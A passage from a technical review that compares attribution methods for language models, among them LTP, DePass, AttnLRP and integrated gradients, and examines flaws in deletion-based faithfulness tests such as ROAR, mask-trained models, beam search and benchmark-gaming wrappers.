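| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Gradient×input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

Integrated gradients beat DePass on SQuAD and IMDb. Mean attention, which averages the last position's attention weights, beat both on all three datasets, though it was only 0.41 ahead of integrated gradients on IMDb.

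LTP's lead over attention on the first two datasets comes from its recovery scores. Last-layer attention had a slightly better disruption score than LTP on Known 1000 (5.26 against 5.79), and mean attention had a slightly better one on SQuAD (17.06 against 17.73).

On IMDb, random masking preserved about 85% of the correct answer's probability on average, so even heavily masked reviews usually contain enough evidence. LTP preserved 99.5%. Its scores can be positive or negative, so it can drop words that count against the answer. DePass preserved only 69.7%, so keeping its top-ranked words worked worse than keeping random ones.

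Jantsch and colleagues also tested five other models on Known 1000.

| Model | LTP | Mean attention | Integrated gradients | DePass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.81 | 19.13 | 13.72 | 18.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.83 | 12.85 | 8.63 | 20.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31.03 | 21.01 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.07 | 23.66 | 28.42 | 27.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18.23 | 12.07 | 10.05 | 13.05 |

DePass did best on Qwen3-4B but slightly worse than random scores (9.79) on Qwen2.5-32B. Some of these models were also tested on SQuAD and IMDb, making 12 combinations of model and dataset. LTP had the best total in 10 of them. Integrated gradients beat DePass in seven, and mean attention beat integrated gradients in 11 and DePass in nine.

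Some of these wins are narrow, and the results come from a single run. On SQuAD, integrated gradients beat DePass by less than 3 points on three models but lost to it by 44 points on Qwen3-4B.

The success of mean attention is surprising given the earlier evidence against attention weights. The task may partly explain it on SQuAD, where the model can copy the answer from the paragraph, so the weights at the last position may show where it found the answer. But this doesn't explain IMDb, where mean attention had the best total of any method on Llama-2-7B, with 31.85 against 26.32 for LTP.

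### Why DePass may fail on reviews

Jantsch and colleagues attribute LTP's results on IMDb to its use of gates and attention weights as well as content. Their tests of different weightings only partly support this. The next table gives totals for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb as weight shifts from gates, queries and keys to content.

| Weight on content | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
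| Total | 6.54 | 24.80 | 36.78 | 38.26 | 37.64 | 27.72 | 27.44 |

With a weight of 1, LTP holds the attention weights and gates fixed, as a purely vector-based method would, and it still scores 27.44. Fixed attention is therefore probably not the main reason for DePass's −15.84. DePass differs from this version of LTP mainly in how it divides each neuron's output, so the softmax is the most likely cause. Nobody has confirmed this by changing DePass's rule and repeating the IMDb test. The comparison in which the softmax beat a linear rule used only the short prompts of Known 1000.

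The default setting scores 38.26 here but 30.17 in the main results for the same model and dataset, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable. However, this 8-point difference is much smaller than the gap between DePass and the content-only version of LTP.

Following the attention weights through the queries and keys improved LTP's score from 28.37, when it used only the value path in attention, to 38.26, with the gates at their default setting in both cases. You et al. found the opposite for LRP on BERT, where treating the attention weights as constant brought the scores closer to leave-one-out results. The best treatment of attention may depend on the model and the test.

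### The same model with different masking

Both groups tested DePass on Known 1000 with Llama-2-7B. Hong and colleagues found that it had better comprehensiveness than the attention-based methods, but Jantsch and colleagues measured its disruption at 7.55, worse than mean attention (5.97) and last-layer attention (6.53).

The masking method may explain the disagreement. Removing "Audible.com" from the prompt leaves "is owned by", which is still readable but starts at a different position. Setting the embeddings to zero keeps every position but gives the model vectors it never saw in training. Zeroing also resembles the calculation behind linear decompositions. If attention weights, gates and normalization stayed fixed, zeroing a token's embedding would lower the logit by exactly that token's score.

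*ICE* (2026) also finds, across languages, that faithfulness results depend on how the test alters the text. It reports smaller differences between methods on long texts, with gaps of less than 2.1% on IMDb and 11.8% on SST-2. If this applies more widely, short prompts may exaggerate the differences that users would see on long ones.

Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing can produce unfamiliar inputs. As a check, they compared LTP with activation patching, which replaces one internal component's output and reruns the model. They used both methods to score all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on indirect object identification. The scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. The agreement supports LTP's backward rules,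 but the test covered attention heads rather than input tokens.

### Newer methods and a reversed ranking

Huang and Chan also reported that their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on their corrected version of soft comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM is another hybrid. It splits a head's output into one term per token, as vector-based methods do, then scores each term by its dot product with the gradient of the next token's logit and sets negative scores to zero.

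DeltaTrace, from October 2026, runs the model once on the full prompt and once with the context tokens replaced by the end-of-sequence token, then divides the measured difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. For attention, it uses the actual changes between the two runs, whereas LTP uses derivatives. If the replacement lowers an attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and the value it multiplies from 5 to 1, their product falls by 2.8, from 3 to 0.2. DeltaTrace attributes 1.6 of that drop to the change in the value (4 × the average weight of 0.4) and 1.2 to the change in the weight (0.4 × the average value of 3).

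Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace scored best on 10 tasks in one of their deletion tests. DeltaTrace's reference run may give it an advantage, especially if the test masks tokens the same way that run does.

Their results for older methods are more informative, because they had no stake in those methods. Information Flow Routes, a vector-based method related to ALTI, beat AttnLRP on all 13 tasks. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, it scored 0.075 and AttnLRP scored 0.155, where lower is better. In the tests by Jantsch and colleagues, Information Flow Routes did worse than random scores on Known 1000 for all six models, while LTP, whose rules resemble AttnLRP's, usually came first. The two studies differ in their tasks, masking and outputs (a whole response in one, a single token in the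 other), so it's unclear why the order reversed.

### Explaining a model's mistakes

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study errors on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. In each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model to a correct answer. They then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. They found a clear pair in only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

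In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma anyway. AttnLRP showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had too little influence. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word counted clearly against writing a comma. Input scores revealed a likely cause for most of the clear cases on three benchmarks, but left many of the mathematical errors unexplained.

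An appendix compares three attribution methods on 60 failures. Tan and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens until the model stopped preferring the wrong token.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP with fixed attention | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Both versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, and holding attention fixed made little difference. However, the test counted any new prediction as a success, even another wrong one. The comparison also left out integrated gradients and forward decompositions such as DePass, so it provides little evidence about how the two families compare in general.

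### Running costs

Jantsch and colleagues timed LTP and DePass on the same hardware. The table gives their times in seconds.

| Model | Known 1000, LTP | Known 1000, DePass | SQuAD, LTP | SQuAD, DePass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.98 | 14.91 | 129 | 5,452 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.33 | 15.74 | 142 | 6,987 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.00 | 9.04 | 119 | 4,905 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.55 | 16.87 | 171 | 10,809 |

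LTP was two to three times as fast as DePass on the short prompts and 41 to 63 times as fast on SQuAD. DePass has to carry more parts as the text gets longer, and it processes them in batches when they don't fit in memory. Batching keeps its peak memory close to LTP's. With Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, DePass peaked at 17.2 gigabytes and LTP at 17.5.

DePass is still much faster than switching off components one at a time. Hong and colleagues scored the neurons in one layer of Llama-2-7B in 7.2 seconds with DePass, compared with 321 seconds by switching off each neuron.

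LTP needs one forward and one backward pass per target, like gradient×input. DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and its extra memory grows linearly with text length. Integrated gradients with 100 steps needs about 100 forward and backward passes.

Backward methods need more computation when users want a separate explanation for every generated token, because each token is a new target. A 500-token answer requires 500 backward calculations, while a forward decomposition covers every position in one run if memory allows. Tan and colleagues reduced the time AttnLRP takes by processing several targets at once. With a 63-token input, handling 16 targets together made the calculation 13 times as fast but used 16 times as much memory. With a 1,508-token input, it was only 1.8 times as fast.

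## Experiments that check the tests themselves

Most of the evidence on vector-based methods comes from deletion tests, and several groups have run experiments on how well those tests measure faithfulness. Few of the experiments included a vector-based method, but the problems these groups found could affect any method ranked by a deletion test.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on whole reviews has probably never processed one with half its words masked. If its confidence falls on such a review, the cause may be the loss of an important word or just that the text is unlike its training data.

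Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. They took a network with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore held most of the useful information, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unlike its training data.

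Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They removed the top-ranked pixels from all training and test images, trained a new network, and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained after random pixels were removed. On three image collections, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. Two methods that combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better.

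### Retraining on text

Words in a text often carry the same information, which causes a problem for ROAR. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a method may correctly rank "great" first, but a new model trained without that word can use "liked" instead. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, recalculates the scores with the new model, and repeats. "Liked" should then move to the top of the ranking and be masked in the next round.

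The table gives their results for RoBERTa-base. A score of 0 is no better than random masking, and 100 means that the first masking step removes all the useful information. The bAbI tasks are artificial question-answering exercises. The table leaves out two sets of medical records, for which the results had very wide margins of error.

| Dataset | Gradient norm | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients |
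| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients did best on reviews and sentence pairs but worst on all three bAbI tasks. It is therefore a strong baseline on sentiment, but beating it on a bAbI task would mean much less. All these scores are unsigned, so the test doesn't cover signed versions.

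The obvious objection to retraining is that it tests a different model. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the missing inputs were very likely informative to the original model too, but this doesn't always follow. Suppose every negative review contains both "awful" and a one-star rating, and the original model uses only the rating. If a method gives the rating a high score but wrongly gives "awful" one too, both are masked and the new model's accuracy still falls. Madsen and colleagues accept that their retraining test evaluates a type of model rather than a particular one.

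The masking can also reveal the correct label. If a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the new model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look worse than it is but never better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a 2023 critique with a 2026 workshop version, reports another flaw, a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

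### Training a model to expect missing words

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) avoid needing a second model by adding a copy of each text, with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden, to the first model's training data. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points.

They give a further reason for doing so. If someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains its predictions by masking the word, every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which the sentiment training never covered. That output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

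The next table shows how this training changed comprehensiveness, in percentage points. "Search" is a method by Hase and colleagues that tries many selections of tokens and keeps the best. Each cell gives the score for ordinary BERT models, then for the specially trained ones.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | LIME | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 34.0 → 43.2 | 82.2 → 75.3 | 88.0 → 86.2 |
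| BoolQ | 16.8 → 12.2 | 52.0 → 36.3 | 72.8 → 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 26.5 → 20.9 | 47.6 → 34.0 | 56.3 → 38.7 |
| FEVER | 17.8 → 13.7 | 33.9 → 22.1 | 37.7 → 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 15.5 → 11.8 | 39.8 → 28.6 | 40.0 → 27.0 |

On every dataset except SNLI, the scores of all three methods fell by between a fifth and just over a third. But the order of the methods barely changed, and LIME scored well above integrated gradients throughout. Unfamiliar inputs seem to inflate the scores more than they change the rankings, which is reassuring for comparisons between methods on the same model.

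The results from the mask-trained RoBERTa models described earlier only partly match those from the retraining test. For unsigned scores on SST-2, Madsen and colleagues found the same order in both tests, with integrated gradients first and gradient×input last. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients and gradient norm scored almost the same (29.1 and 28.5), whereas retraining had put integrated gradients well behind.

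### How familiar is the mask token?

Defenders of the tests on BERT can reply that the mask token is familiar to the model, because BERT learned to fill in masked words. Hase and colleagues provide some support for this. They removed the same random tokens in five ways from texts for ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. On SST-2, setting the embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens did. This favours Modarressi and colleagues' choice of replacement over the zeroed embeddings that Jantsch and colleagues used for models without a mask token.

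Many deletion tests mask half the text or more, but models like BERT are usually trained with only about 12% to 15% of tokens masked. Fine-tuning on unmasked text may also erase what a model learned about the mask token. Madsen and colleagues tested this by masking every token. A model should then do at least as well as always predicting the most common class, but RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. The mask token therefore seems acceptable when a test masks few tokens, but doubtful when it masks many.

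Every method masks the same number of tokens at each step, so any damage that masks do regardless of position affects all methods equally. The masks bias the comparison only if one method tends to choose tokens whose masking makes the model behave oddly, and there is no obvious reason why DecompX would do this more than integrated gradients.

### Searching for the best score

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, one could search for the ranking with the best scores. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) did this with beam search on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, deleting words instead of masking them. Edin and colleagues later used beam search to find the limits for normalized AOPC.

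| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Even a search that kept only one candidate at each step beat LIME and ran more than 10 times as fast. A thorough enough search must also match or beat DecompX, since it looks for the best possible ranking.

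Zhou and Shah found little evidence that the search exploits meaningless quirks of the classifier. The search still did best on a different measure, the share of words they had to remove before the prediction flipped (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME). They also added random noise to the rankings, reasoning that a ranking built on quirks would collapse. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than the other methods' but stayed the highest.

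The search's results were more mixed when the right answer was known. Zhou and Shah gave the texts random labels and then planted words that revealed those labels, much as in the shortcut tests described earlier. When they inserted a revealing sentence for one class only, 92% of the search's top-ranked words came from that sentence, compared with 84% for LIME. When both classes had such sentences, the search scored 67% and gradient norm 70%, although gradient norm had the worst comprehensiveness of any real method. When they swapped small words and punctuation marks according to the label, SHAP did better than the search.

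The search finds which words to remove, and in what order, to change the prediction fastest. It doesn't show how the model combined those words, and it ranks them without giving them meaningful scores. If faithfulness were defined by the deletion score, there would be little reason to develop vector-based methods, because a search would score better. People who still want a decomposition must think that faithfulness involves something more, which a deletion test can't measure. Zhou and Shah would rather judge explanations by whether they help people with practical tasks, such as finding a spurious correlation.

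### Better scores with the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores without changing the explanations or the predictions on complete texts. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted tokens, or had those tokens removed. A wrapper program sent complete texts to the ordinary classifier. For the other two kinds, it bypassed the classifier and returned whatever confidence would give the best score.

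Suppose the classifier is 70% confident in "positive" for a full review and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. If the wrapper instead returns 0% for the shortened review, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7. The table shows the effect on ERASER's film reviews, where the F1 score stayed at 92.4.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
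| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random highlights scored higher than LIME did without it. Hsia and colleagues conclude that these measures are not suitable as benchmarks.

Like the varying limits on AOPC, this problem mainly affects comparisons between models, not comparisons of methods on the same classifier. Two models with the same predictions and the same heat maps can score 0.18 and 0.89. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that modifying a model made it more explainable.

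Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a test that gives the selected words to a separate model trained on randomly masked text. They picked the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data, without looking inside the classifier. The separate model reached 83.7% accuracy from 10 such words and 92.4% from 100, close to the original classifier's 92.5%. This adds to the earlier doubts about testing DecompX by training a new BERT on the tokens DecompX selects.

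### Tests that resemble a method

As discussed earlier, a leave-one-out test only checks a method's agreement with another attribution method. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that longer deletion tests have the same problem, because they measure how much a method resembles the test. They compared three methods on SST-2:

- Leave-one-out deletes each word and measures the change.
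- Marg replaces each word with the alternatives that BERT considers likely and averages over them.
- HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing all the other words with padding.

By changing how the test altered the text, they could make any of the three come first. The table gives the AOPC scores.

| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words with BERT's guesses | Pad unimportant words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
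| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods at all, which seems too strong. Marg's lead with BERT's guesses is only 0.013, and HEDGE came last with both ways of altering the top words. HEDGE won only when the test padded the unimportant words instead, which changes what the test measures as well as how it alters the text. A more modest conclusion is that a small lead under one kind of replacement is weak evidence that a method is better.

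Ju and colleagues tested no gradient-based or vector-based methods. Neither kind of method removes words to calculate its scores, so both have less of this advantage than LIME or leave-one-out. That makes it more impressive that DecompX beat LIME in Edin and colleagues' tests.

A test can still favour the family of methods it resembles. Integrated gradients with a mask-token baseline follows a path from a fully masked text to the real one, so it partly resembles a test that uses mask tokens. Vector-based methods are closer to tests that zero the embeddings or freeze the attention weights. On this reasoning, the mask-token tests on BERT should not have favoured DecompX, and Jantsch and colleagues' zeroed embeddings should have helped DePass, yet DePass did badly on reviews. Resemblance to the test therefore doesn't explain the main results for DecompX or DePass.

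### How often the metrics recognize a real explanation

Faithfulness metrics can give opposite results for the same text. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) describes a one-sentence film review for which LIME was the best of four methods by one metric and the worst by sufficiency, while leave-one-out was the worst by the first metric and the best by sufficiency.

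To find out which metrics to trust, they made 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of dataset and model. One explanation in each pair came from LIME, leave-one-out, plain gradients or integrated gradients, and the other consisted of random numbers. A good metric should rate the real explanation as better. The table gives the results for BERT, averaged over three datasets, and the average number of model runs each metric requires.

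| Metric | Prefers the real explanation | Model runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Whether the probability rises steadily as words return | 73.3% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction flips | 67.6% | 39 |
| Correlation between scores and single-word effects | 66.9% | 87 |
| Whether removing the top word flips the prediction | 8.1% | 1 |

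The last metric does so badly because removing one word rarely flips a prediction, so both explanations usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which most comparisons in this field already use.

But even comprehensiveness gave the real explanation no better score than the random one in almost a quarter of the pairs. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a single heat map is faithful, although many of these errors should cancel out in an average over hundreds of texts. Telling a real explanation from random numbers is also an easy task, and presumably easier than telling DecompX from integrated gradients.

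The figure may also understate how good the metrics are. Chan and colleagues assume that a real explanation is nearly always more faithful than a random one, but some of their explanations reduced the gradient to its mean, and signed gradient scores like these can do worse than random masking. A metric that correctly rated such an explanation below a random one would get a lower score.

The result also depends on the setup. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) applied the same check to the soft tests. Soft comprehensiveness scored the real explanation above the random one 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness, and the metrics again ranked different attribution methods first. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to extend the check to explanations written in words. A similar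 experiment on token attributions could use a harder comparison than random numbers.

### Checking the sign of the top token

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) check whether the sign of a token's score matches the token's effect on the model's confidence. Most metrics ignore this. They remove the token whose score is largest in absolute value and measure how the confidence changes. If the score is positive but removing the token makes the model more confident, the explanation counts as a violation.

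The experiment covered nine methods, including an early vector-based one from Kobayashi and colleagues that multiplies the attention weight by the vector length. That method and raw attention had the most violations. Both give only positive scores, so they fail whenever the token they rank highest counts against the prediction. Attention multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative, generally did best. The table shows violation rates for attention and three variants on two text datasets and a set of questions about images.

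| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Multiplying by the size of the gradient halves the violations on Yelp even though the scores still have no sign. So a method can reduce violations by choosing a better top token as well as by getting the sign right. The poor result for vector length is weak evidence about signed decompositions such as DecompX, which came later. Also, the Yelp and AG News models were recurrent and convolutional networks with one attention layer, not Transformers like BERT.

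Like leave-one-out, the violation test removes only one token, so it can miss the joint effect of several words. Even a tiny rise in confidence would count as a violation.

Liu and colleagues also found that explanations with and without violations had similar sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. A deletion test averages over many tokens, so it can miss a wrong sign on the most prominent token, which users of a heat map would probably notice first.

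Some recent work on how to score deletion tests includes vector-based methods. Edin and colleagues' 2025 revision covers DecompX, and Huang and Chan's 2026 correction to the soft tests covers Grad-ELLM, which is partly vector-based. The fairer comparison of DecompX and integrated gradients suggested earlier would address more of these doubts if it also used a mask-trained BERT and several kinds of replacement.
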